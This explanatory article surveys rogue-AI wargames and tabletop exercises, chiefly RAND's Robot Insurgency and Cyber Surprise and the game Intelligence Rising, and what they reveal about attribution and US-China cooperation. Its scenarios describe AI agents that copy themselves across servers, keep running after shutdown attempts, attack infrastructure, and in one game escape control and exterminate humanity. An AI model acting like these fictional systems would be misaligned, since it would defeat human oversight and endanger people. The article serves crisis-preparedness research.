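# Wargames and tabletop exercises about rogue AI

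## What are rogue-AI exercises, and how are they run?

A rogue-AI exercise is a structured role-play in which people act as government officials, heads of AI companies or other decision-makers and respond to an artificial intelligence that has become dangerous or escaped human control. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried early versions in 2017. Think tanks, universities and AI companies have since adopted the format, and RAND, an American public-policy research organisation, now runs a long series of these exercises. A session usually lasts between two and four hours. The organisers present the AI as part of a fictional scenario to learn how people make decisions in response, not to test an AI system.

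### The vocabulary

The terms come from military planning and crisis training, and practitioners use them loosely. "Exercise" is the broadest term and covers any structured role-play of a crisis or contest. A wargame is an exercise in which opposing players make moves that change the situation the others face. For example, if one team plays Washington and another plays Beijing, the Beijing team might secretly restart an AI project that both had agreed to pause, and the Washington team would have to deal with the consequences. In a tabletop exercise, players discuss their response to a scenario, and often no one plays the opponent. A typical case would be a firm's IT managers talking through a ransomware attack. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes small groups working through a scenario under time pressure, all from the same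 prompts.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) instead sort games by size in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. In their scheme, a decision game takes an hour or two, a tabletop exercise needs more time and preparation, and a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. They call their own game, Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, but its teams compete and hide information from one another, so it is also a wargame by the definition above.

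A run is one group playing an exercise once. RAND gave Robot Insurgency, its scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, to four groups of players, for a total of four runs. The facilitator leads the run, and in RAND's exercise the facilitator played the US National Security Advisor chairing a meeting. Adjudication means deciding what a move achieves. For example, when a player orders the theft of a rival company's AI model, the facilitator might roll a die and announce that the theft failed. Afterwards the organisers may publish an after-action report, a written account of what players did and said.

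A rogue AI is a system acting outside the control of its developer and of every government. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) would qualify if it copied itself onto servers in a dozen countries and kept running after its developer tried to switch it off. It would not qualify if it were working for a hostile intelligence service, however much damage it did. Many accounts trace rogue behaviour to misalignment, meaning that the system does not pursue the aims its developers intended, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, also allow for malfunction.

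Loss of control is the event or process by which people become unable to direct or stop an AI system, but definitions differ on what qualifies. Stix and colleagues found that the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply it to a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, a much lower threshold. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists as a recent example the July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a model evaluation. Under the Singapore definition, such an incident counts only if there is no clear way to regain control.

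Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though this may require great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. Most exercises fall in the middle category because players need a serious emergency in which they still have decisions to make.

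### A session from briefing to debrief

RAND's format is simpler. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that recommends a course of action to the president. They represented the interests of their office but didn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. RAND sets the story 12 to 18 months ahead and asks players to assume the world is otherwise much as it is today.

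An expert first briefs the group on the crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow from each option. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the expert briefs the group again. At the end the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first-turn recommendations now that they know more. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs.

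This exercise involves very little adjudication. The organisers prepare the scenario for both turns in advance, so a group can expect the crisis to get worse in the second turn even if it gave excellent advice in the first.

Sessions with rival teams need more elaborate procedures. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes how the early forms of Intelligence Rising worked. In some sessions the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role; a later version provided printed sheets on each organisation and character. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated, then chose private moves, which they could hide from their rivals, and public moves, which everyone heard about. For example, a government could announce a safety agreement while funding a secret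 laboratory. The facilitator worked out the combined result and presented it as a "world update" at the start of the next turn. In the structured version that followed, all teams committed to their moves before any of them learned the others' choices.

Players had to be realistic but not timid. Avin and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that one action in ten should be one the player would give only a 10 per cent chance. In the debrief, the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden. The players judged how well they had served their role's goals and could record where they thought the facilitator had got an outcome wrong.

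Adjudication in these games depends heavily on one person, the facilitator. Dice can instead settle whether a research project succeeds; in one early version of the game, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it had assigned to the project. A matrix game scores an action on the resources behind it. Larger wargames may use a white cell, one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate, which helps if players would otherwise suspect the facilitator of bias. But players in Intelligence Rising may propose almost any policy they like, and no table of rules covers everything they think of. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators make many rulings on the spot and have differed in how they make them, including on how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The facilitator's own view of AI can therefore determine whether the AI in a given run goes rogue.

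### Why use a game at all?

Both RAND and the designers of Intelligence Rising cite a 1996 essay by Edward Parson, "What Can You Learn from a Game?". Avin and colleagues take from it three conditions under which role-play suits a problem:

1. Key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
2. The options open to them are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Many complex organisations may have to work together.

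They add two more from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: people expect large changes, and the decision-makers are in conflict. The first matters because forecasters can extrapolate from current or past cases only when they expect small changes.

A rogue AI fits all five rather well. If one had spread through data centres in both the United States and China, whether disconnecting the American ones helped would depend on what China did with its own. China's choice would depend in turn on whether it believed the United States had lost control of the system or was using it as a weapon. An analyst working alone can guess at each step but has to argue both sides. No one has a full list of the options either. It is unclear, for example, whether a government can order every cloud company to shut down, or whether the order would reach the right machines in time. Agencies, AI developers,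 power utilities and foreign ministries would all have to act, some of them against their own interests, and no government has a comparable case to draw on.

These games do not forecast what will happen, and their organisers mostly do not claim that they do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, though they also use it to explore possible futures. In an introduction to the RAND series, Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues argue that Washington's policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) is likely to develop through crises, rather than chiefly through rules made in advance. They want officials to find out in a rehearsal which plans and capabilities they lack.

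### Where the format comes from

The Prussian army developed the modern wargame in the late eighteenth century, with two teams fighting over a territory on a board. By the 1960s analysts were using wargames to study nuclear catastrophes and look for ways to limit the casualties of a nuclear war. Wargames came to include diplomacy and, later, cyber operations as well as troop movements. They still centered on rival teams making moves against each other, and Intelligence Rising comes from this tradition.

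RAND's exercises derive from the "Day After" method, which RAND researchers had described in print by 2003. A group of players faces a plausible crisis that has already begun and reasons through what it means and how to respond. Any opponent appears only in the briefing.

The AI role-plays began in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). That year Avin took part in a three-person role-play in Oxford which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, did not end well. For two years the game was free-form, and players picked their own roles and did whatever they could think of. More than 30 events followed, with between three and 70 participants. A design workshop in 2019 gave the game a fixed structure.

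RAND's AI series is younger and has grown faster. Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. AI companies hold private exercises too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports, citing Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI are among those rehearsing for a rogue AI that attacks critical infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" and said it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable.

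### The main exercises compared

RAND runs its AI scenarios on a platform called Infinite Potential, and its after-action reports share that title. The first report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year. The report on Societal Warfare covers a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI, and the report on loss of control draws together 26 runs of five scenarios.

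| Exercise (organiser) | Dates | Runs | Whom the players play | Does anyone play China? | Does anyone play the AI? | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere) | Sept 2020 to July 2024 | 43, after more than 30 early events | Two governments and two technology companies | Yes | No | Avin and colleagues on the early game; Gruetzemacher and colleagues on the 43 runs |
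| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | Two months from spring 2025 | 4 | US Principals Committee | No | No | After-action report by Smith and colleagues |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | Report of Oct 2025 | 6 | US national-security officials | No, China acts in the script | No | After-action report by Predd and colleagues |
| Societal Warfare (RAND) | June 2025 to April 2026 | 7 | US Principals Committee | No, China acts in the script | No | After-action report by RAND |
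| Five loss-of-control scenarios (RAND) | June 2025 to Feb 2026 | 26 | One group answering a scripted crisis | Not in the standard format | Not in the standard format | Synthesis by RAND |

The run counts in RAND's reports cannot be added together because the reports overlap. For example, runs of the Business and Civil Society scenario appear in both the loss-of-control synthesis and *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on economic disruption, which also happens to cover 26 runs.

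Two other RAND games deal with rivalry between states more than with rogue AI. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders whose countries are absorbing AGI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down. No one plays the AI in any of the games in the table, but a player does in an exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

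### One government or several rivals

The column about China is the most useful one for judging what an exercise can reveal. In RAND's Principals Committee exercises, all the players represent one government. They may disagree with each other, but the foreign power they worry about appears only as a few paragraphs in a briefing. In Societal Warfare, the scenario requires China to run an influence campaign and then escalate to physical attacks, and the players cannot bargain with China to prevent this.

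If such a group decides to seek Chinese help against a rogue AI, the exercise provides evidence of what people in American roles would propose. It provides no evidence of whether a coalition (rival states or companies acting jointly against a shared threat) would form, because nobody in the room could refuse the proposal. In Intelligence Rising, a rival team can refuse or hold out for better terms. Teams can also act in secret, so one can defect by signing an agreement and evading it while the others comply. Delay, the time lost between the first sign of danger and an effective response, can occur in both kinds of exercise, but only rival teams can lose time by bargaining with each other.

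Parson's first condition requires interacting decision-makers, and a single-government exercise meets it only within that government. But such an exercise is short and easy to attend, which helps attract people who have done the job. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials playing roles they knew firsthand. The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising drew largely on university courses, think tanks, student groups and others with an interest in AI, so the player deciding whether China kept its agreements was more likely to know about AI than about governing China.

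## What do officials do when they cannot tell who attacked?

In the first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment inside water and power systems. The game's intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players, as members of the Principals Committee, must advise the president on who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include taking military action against any state found to be involved and shutting down digital systems.

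In the second turn, set a week later, the committee receives confirmation that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, among other things. They don't communicate, and no one knows what they want.

Smith and colleagues published the results of the four runs in October 2025. They slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not work from identical material.

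### Who the players were

Smith and colleagues' participant table adds up to 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former US government officials. Here, "principals" means people who have held senior posts, and "staff" means officials below that level.

| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
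| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Most of the exercise's evidence about officials therefore comes from one two-hour session. But when all four runs agree, a group of officials and a group made up mainly of junior analysts have reached the same view separately, which makes the finding somewhat more credible even with so small a sample.

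RAND invited current and former officials from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration. The team began with people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies with wider national-security duties and followed up on recommendations. It wanted a mix of technical experts and non-technical policymakers with an interest in AI.

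That method probably made it easier for participants to suspect a rogue AI than it would be in a real crisis. Anyone who accepts an invitation to a "Day After AGI" exercise has reason to expect that an AI will be involved, and one option in the first turn was a shutdown to contain AI agents. A real committee would get no such hints, and some of its members might never have considered that a rogue AI could be responsible.

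### How the suspect changed the advice

All four groups debated who was behind the attack, and their advice depended heavily on the answer. Players said that if China had done it, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, above all in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

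Players thought they could not pursue confrontation and cooperation at once. A country that is rushing forces towards the Taiwan Strait will struggle to arrange deep technical cooperation with Beijing in the same week. To contain a rogue AI together, American and Chinese engineers would have to tell each other which of their networks the agents had entered and which defences had failed. That information would also be valuable to an enemy preparing for war, so a government that suspects China of the attack has good reason to withhold it.

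This is the central finding of the exercise, and it means that a coalition depends on attribution (establishing who or what caused the attack). Until US officials have largely ruled out China as the attacker, the case for working with China is weak, and preparing for a conflict could make cooperation harder to arrange later.

Knowing that an AI carried out the attack would still leave other questions open. Players also wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China would be both the source of the disaster and a necessary partner in ending it, and it would have a strong motive to conceal where they came from. If they had escaped from an American company, the US government would have that motive instead. The scenario avoids this difficulty because the agents in the second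 turn have no known owner.

Slow attribution also causes trouble in exercises without a rogue AI. In cyber-crisis games described in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was behind an attack. One said they needed to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". According to RAND's report on its Societal Warfare games, players struggled to identify the culprit in time to act because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were so closely mixed. A rogue AI makes this problem worse in one respect by adding a suspect that would change how the United States should treat its main rival. If the AI is responsible, the United States needs that rival as a partner.

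Uncertainty about who had attacked made the Robot Insurgency players cautious, but they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A real committee would have reason to wait until it knew who the attacker was, but also to act before the next attack.

### Measures that would make sense whoever was to blame

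Players looked for a way around the problem in what RAND calls no-regret responses, steps worth taking whatever the investigation finds. They named several:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

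Most of these measures are defensive and happen on American soil, so they commit Washington to neither confrontation nor cooperation. But Chinese officials who saw the United States securing its military communications during a crisis might mistake this for preparation for war.

Some players in every run also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI. They wanted a plan for keeping research and development going during a cyberattack. That would be hard to combine with isolating data centres, because the developers of defensive AI need them too. Someone would have to decide quickly which data centres were safe enough to leave running.

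### Doubts about shutdowns and counterattacks

Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could switch off dangerous machines on a large scale, and asked instead for ways to shut down only the riskiest systems. They didn't know which systems those were, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list covers whole sectors, such as water and power, and is too broad for an official to use in deciding which pumping station to disconnect.

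A targeted shutdown would require the government to know what equipment is in use and to reach the companies that make and operate it, some of them abroad, since many robots may be imported. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a compromised system might not respond to a shutdown command sent through its own software. Both groups that did backcasting raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch inside every connected product would give considerable power to whoever controlled it, including anyone who stole that control.

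Players also worried about the serious social and economic harm they expected from their own emergency measures, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. In two runs, they discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the threat could justify it, while others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Neither group settled the question, but both wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

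Every group in the second turn wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to far more destructive military measures. Players also wanted to capture and study copies of the agents, though many noted that the expertise this requires is concentrated in private AI companies. They asked what might motivate such a system and whether anyone could communicate with it. They also wanted rules of engagement (instructions on when and how armed forces may use force) for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

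Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread this far. RAND's designers chose how far the agents had spread, so this pessimism is partly a reaction to the script and is not evidence of how far a real rogue AI would get in a week. The list of things players tried to use but did not have is more useful, because most of those gaps would matter in a milder crisis too.

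### The wish for a line to Beijing

Once players knew that the attacker was an AI, all four groups called international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a back channel (a private line of communication between governments) in place before any such crisis. Officials on both sides could use it to learn about the danger and later to coordinate a response. Players doubted that diplomats could set one up from scratch in the time the scenario allowed. The United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026, more than a year after the runs began.

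A channel between rivals has to work during the emergency. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making normal communication unreliable. They were thinking of coordination in general, but the point applies especially to rivals. If Beijing received a message asking it to disconnect its data centres, it would need to know that an American official had sent it and not the AI.

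RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country could manage some dangers of advanced AI alone, including crises set off by autonomous agents, and that the two will not cooperate without deliberate diplomacy. Its main precedent is a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is much easier to make than the one players had in mind, because each government can keep it by controlling its own forces, without opening any network to the other.

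Players still worried that China and other states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for flexible ways to deter them while the United States dealt with the cyberattack. In effect, they wanted to deter China and also ask for its help. That may be sensible, and it suggests that confrontation and cooperation are easier to combine than players made it sound. The United States could raise its military readiness a little while talking privately with China. Whether that would work depends on which of the two signals Chinese leaders believed.

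### Cyber Surprise: the same doubt with a Chinese advantage

Players in another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, faced a similar puzzle but tended towards the opposite conclusion. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which automates software work such as analysing code and repairing its weaknesses. As the system comes into use, American spies start to lose access to Chinese networks they have long been able to enter. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers severe disruption as a typhoon approaches.

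The evidence points to the Chinese government but does not prove it was responsible. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, the government might have ordered the attacks, its AI might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion. RAND ran the exercise six times in 2025, with players again acting as members of the Principals Committee. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials.

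Many participants argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and were prepared to risk retaliation to prevent it. Yet they had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

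An AI out of control was a real possibility in this exercise too, but players did not generally turn towards cooperation. The order of events may explain much of the difference. Cyber Surprise players hear about a Chinese breakthrough before they hear about any attack, so they start with a suspect and a reason to fear it. In Robot Insurgency, the first news is of dead Americans and damage around the world, and it does not point to any particular country. A real crisis could begin either way, and the first report might shape a government's advice for days.

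The case for sabotage depends on which explanation is true. If LING MAO had escaped its operators, both governments might need it disabled. But Chinese officials who found American hackers inside their most advanced AI system would have little reason to see this as help, and might even blame the Americans for the loss of control. Sabotage that would be useful as part of a joint operation could start a conflict if one government carried it out alone.

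In Two Moonshots, RAND's exercise about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, players' choices also depended on what they had feared most beforehand. Predd and colleagues report that players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who stressed the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All the players saw the same intelligence. So better attribution would remove one source of disagreement, but officials would still differ over which mistake they most wanted to avoid.

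### What certainty is worth: a worked example

A simple calculation shows how the advice can depend on which mistakes people fear, and how long it makes sense to wait for better evidence. Its units stand for harm of any kind. All the amounts are invented, and no exercise has measured them.

Suppose Washington has only two suspects, China and a rogue AI, and two policies, mobilising against China or cooperating with it. The right policy costs nothing. If Washington cooperates and China turns out to be the attacker, the mistake costs 60. If it mobilises and the attacker turns out to be a rogue AI, the mistake costs 100, because the agents keep spreading while the two powers confront each other. Call the probability of a rogue AI *p*. The expected cost of each policy (the cost of the mistake multiplied by the chance of making it) is then:

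- cooperating: 60 × (1 − *p*)
- mobilising: 100 × *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5 per cent, and cooperation is the better choice above that. Washington should therefore cooperate even when it thinks China is the more likely culprit, say by 60 per cent to 40, because mobilising against the wrong enemy would do more damage.

Now suppose that investigators can establish the truth for certain given enough time, and that each day of waiting adds a loss of 5. Certainty removes the risk of choosing the wrong policy, so it is worth as much as the expected loss under the better policy available now. At 37.5 per cent that loss is 37.5, which justifies waiting up to 7.5 days.

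| Probability of a rogue AI | Expected cost of cooperating | Expected cost of mobilising | Better policy now | Longest wait worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 10 | Mobilise | 2 days |
| 25% | 45 | 25 | Mobilise | 5 days |
| 37.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 | Equal | 7.5 days |
| 50% | 30 | 50 | Cooperate | 6 days |
| 80% | 12 | 80 | Cooperate | 2.4 days |

Waiting is worth most when the two policies look equally good, and much less when the evidence strongly favours one. In Robot Insurgency the committee learns the truth after a week, and with these numbers a week's delay means a loss of 35. A government that puts the probability at 37.5 per cent would gain slightly by waiting for the answer, but one that puts it at 50 per cent should already have started cooperating.

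Real investigators are rarely certain. Suppose the officials' investigators name the right culprit nine times out of ten, whichever culprit it is. At 37.5 per cent, following their verdict would reduce the expected loss from 37.5 to 7.5. That reduction of 30 would justify waiting up to six days, so even a fallible investigation can justify most of the wait that a perfect one would.

No-regret measures, such as better defences and isolated data centres, reduce the daily loss from waiting. If they cut it from 5 to 3, the longest worthwhile wait at a probability of 37.5 per cent would rise to 12.5 days. The prospect of further attacks increases the daily loss, and at 10 the limit falls to less than four days. That is a reason to act sooner on whichever policy looks better, but players said the prospect of more attacks would make them more aggressive. A committee could therefore mobilise at a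 probability where cooperation is the better policy by this calculation.

The example can also account for Cyber Surprise. Players there feared a permanent loss of power to China, so wrongly trusting Beijing would seem far worse to them. If the loss from that mistake is 300 instead of 60, Washington should cooperate only when the probability of a rogue AI exceeds 75 per cent. Players also expected to lose their access to Chinese networks, which made each day of waiting more harmful. Two committees that reason the same way and hold the same view of the evidence could therefore give opposite advice because they expect different losses.

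### Why both capitals have to be convinced

A coalition also requires China's agreement, and Chinese leaders would have to worry about making their own mistakes. They would presumably know whether they had ordered the attack, but they might not know whether the United States had launched the agents as a weapon, or had lost control of them and was hiding the fact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would lose 120 by opening its networks to a hostile United States, and 80 by wrongly refusing to cooperate against a rogue AI. China should then cooperate only if it puts the probability of a rogue AI above 120 ÷ 200, or 60 per cent.

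If both governments put the probability at 50 per cent, Washington wants to cooperate because its threshold is 37.5 per cent, but Beijing refuses because its threshold is 60 per cent. No coalition forms, even though the two governments agree about the evidence. They would need evidence that takes them both past 60 per cent and that Chinese officials could check for themselves. An American intelligence finding that clears China might satisfy the White House but leave Beijing wondering whether it was a cover story.

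Doubt about the other side's answer raises the threshold further. Suppose Washington offers to cooperate against a rogue AI, Beijing refuses, and the United States ends up as badly off as if it had mobilised, with a loss of 100. If Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing would accept, it needs to be about 55 per cent sure that a rogue AI is responsible before the offer is worthwhile. If it thinks the chance is one in four, it needs to be about 71 per cent sure. Beijing can make the same calculation about Washington, so mutual doubt gives both governments a reason to hold back, even if each would cooperate if it were sure of the other's answer. Officials who had already talked through such a crisis on a back channel might have a better idea of what the other side would do.

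Robot Insurgency cannot help estimate those chances, because nobody played China. No one could set conditions for Beijing's help, such as an end to American restrictions on chip exports, or remind the players what they had recommended a week earlier. A group that had advised sending ships to the Taiwan Strait therefore did no diplomatic damage within the game.

Players also learned in the second turn, as a fact, that a rogue AI was responsible. In a real crisis, one agency would more likely reach that judgement with some level of confidence, while other agencies and foreign governments disputed it. The players never had to decide how much evidence they needed before acting, or persuade anyone who doubted the attribution. All four runs support the narrower conclusion that Americans in these roles want China's cooperation once they are sure a rogue AI is responsible.

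An opponent who reacts would supply part of what is missing. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise the Washington think tank CSIS held in July 2026, an AI agent played Beijing against American lawmakers. After the American team spread its defences across traditional infrastructure and newer AI systems, the agent concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. The American players therefore faced the consequences of how they had arranged their defences. However, the agent was playing an attacker rather than a possible partner.

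RAND planned to run Robot Insurgency again with more carefully developed options. Smith and colleagues suggest versions in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Players could also be given ready-made response plans to criticise, which would show whether the plans earlier groups asked for would have helped. RAND also intended to compare the results with those of other scenarios, but its later synthesis of 26 games includes Cyber Surprise and not Robot Insurgency.

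The most direct test of the central finding would be to tell players within hours who attacked. If groups still recommended confronting China, or still could not agree, something other than missing evidence would be the cause.

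## Do rival states and companies join forces, and do their agreements hold?

In Intelligence Rising, unlike in Robot Insurgency, people play the Chinese side, so players can make a deal and then break it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that across 43 of these games, deals to slow down or share the most advanced AI were rare and at least one party usually cheated.

The danger in this game comes mostly from a race to build powerful AI. Players fear what a rival would do with the technology, and a rogue AI usually appears only at the very end, if at all. The game is therefore better evidence about whether rivals can work together to prevent a rogue AI than about whether they could work together to fight one.

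### From free role-play to a game with rules

Avin and colleagues describe an early game in Cambridge in which three players led the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, though a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. Newspaper sources claimed that someone had developed AGI, and put the chance that it was safe at between 25 and 75 per cent. The free-form scenarios varied so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns.

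The 43 games from September 2020 onwards followed a common set of rules, so they are easier to compare. Most had 8 to 12 players. The usual teams were the two governments, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu.

Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has "talent", which represents its researchers, data and computing power. In each round, the teams negotiate, then each team chooses two actions and assigns all its talent to research or products. At least one of the actions must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce new players to the rules. A game has four to six rounds, each of which takes about half an hour and represents two years.

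Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt the next one. One branch leads through language and models of the world, the other through systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each advance opens up products and capabilities, such as automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. The fourth and highest level has two kinds of AI: a single agent that pursues goals, and a collection of specialised services that together could do much the same work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call either one "radically transformative AI", meaning it would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

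The facilitator settles actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. An action that needs only one success has a 70 per cent chance with three dice.

A team wins if it develops radically transformative AI safely, or if it keeps one of its four scores three points above everyone else's for a full round. All the teams lose if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops the technology without adequate safety measures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. This slightly overstates the conflict, because the teams can also lose together and have a reason to bargain to avoid that. But the slides list no victory for a coalition, and players who have just read how their own team can win may start out more competitive than they otherwise would.

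### How the game settles whether an AI is safe

Teams can also spend talent on safety research, which improves their odds later but leaves less talent to speed up their other projects. The facilitator has a team roll for safety when it deploys radically transformative AI, and a bad result generally means disaster for everyone.

Even if every party kept an agreement to wait until they could verify that the AI was safe, the facilitator would typically still roll a die. The roll represents the possibility that the safety methods everyone trusted do not work.

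Several teams often reach the technology in the final round. Each then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the world survives only if every roll succeeds. If each team had an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system, for example, the world would survive 80 per cent of the time with one team, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three.

This rule rewards coordination simply because teams that merge their projects roll once instead of several times. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between competitors, but that conclusion results partly from the rule. The rule also treats the risks of separate projects as independent. If real developers shared their safety research, their systems might succeed or fail together, and a second project would add less danger.

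### One game, from chip embargo to extinction

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the game was in trouble. The story had reached 2026, and the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back the Chinese AI industry. The moderator told the players that this made China more likely to invade Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories.

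Research went well, and by 2027 human-level AI was within reach. No team spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe would eventually happen if this continued, but that the world might avoid it if the teams found a way to collaborate. The teams didn't trust each other enough to do so and kept racing. Later in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

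The players failed to cooperate even though they heard during the game that cooperation was their best hope, which makes the result more interesting. But they chose only to race and to deploy. The moderator added the escape and the nanotechnology to give them a sense of urgency. TIME points out that the rules assume powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will very likely be dangerous. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) claims that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. A game can show how people behave once they accept a fear, but it cannot validate a fear that its designers wrote into the rules.

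### Companies side with their own governments

In most of the 43 games, two blocs formed along national lines. The Chinese government's players often spent most of their turns at the same table as the players of Tencent or Baidu and planned their actions with them, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government's players usually had to spend the early rounds persuading American companies to join them, and the companies wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or helpful policies.

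By the middle of the game, the teams had often created joint organisations, such as an American industry group for AI safety. Later, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often formed a public-private partnership. In many of these partnerships, the company still decided when to deploy the AI, while the government provided military protection. This arrangement gives China less reason to trust a treaty with the United States, because the company that controls the AI did not sign it. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

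Some of this difference comes from the facilitators' rulings. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, but they treated complete nationalisation as acceptable in China. Those rulings may well reflect the two countries accurately, but this part of the difference did not come from the players' choices.

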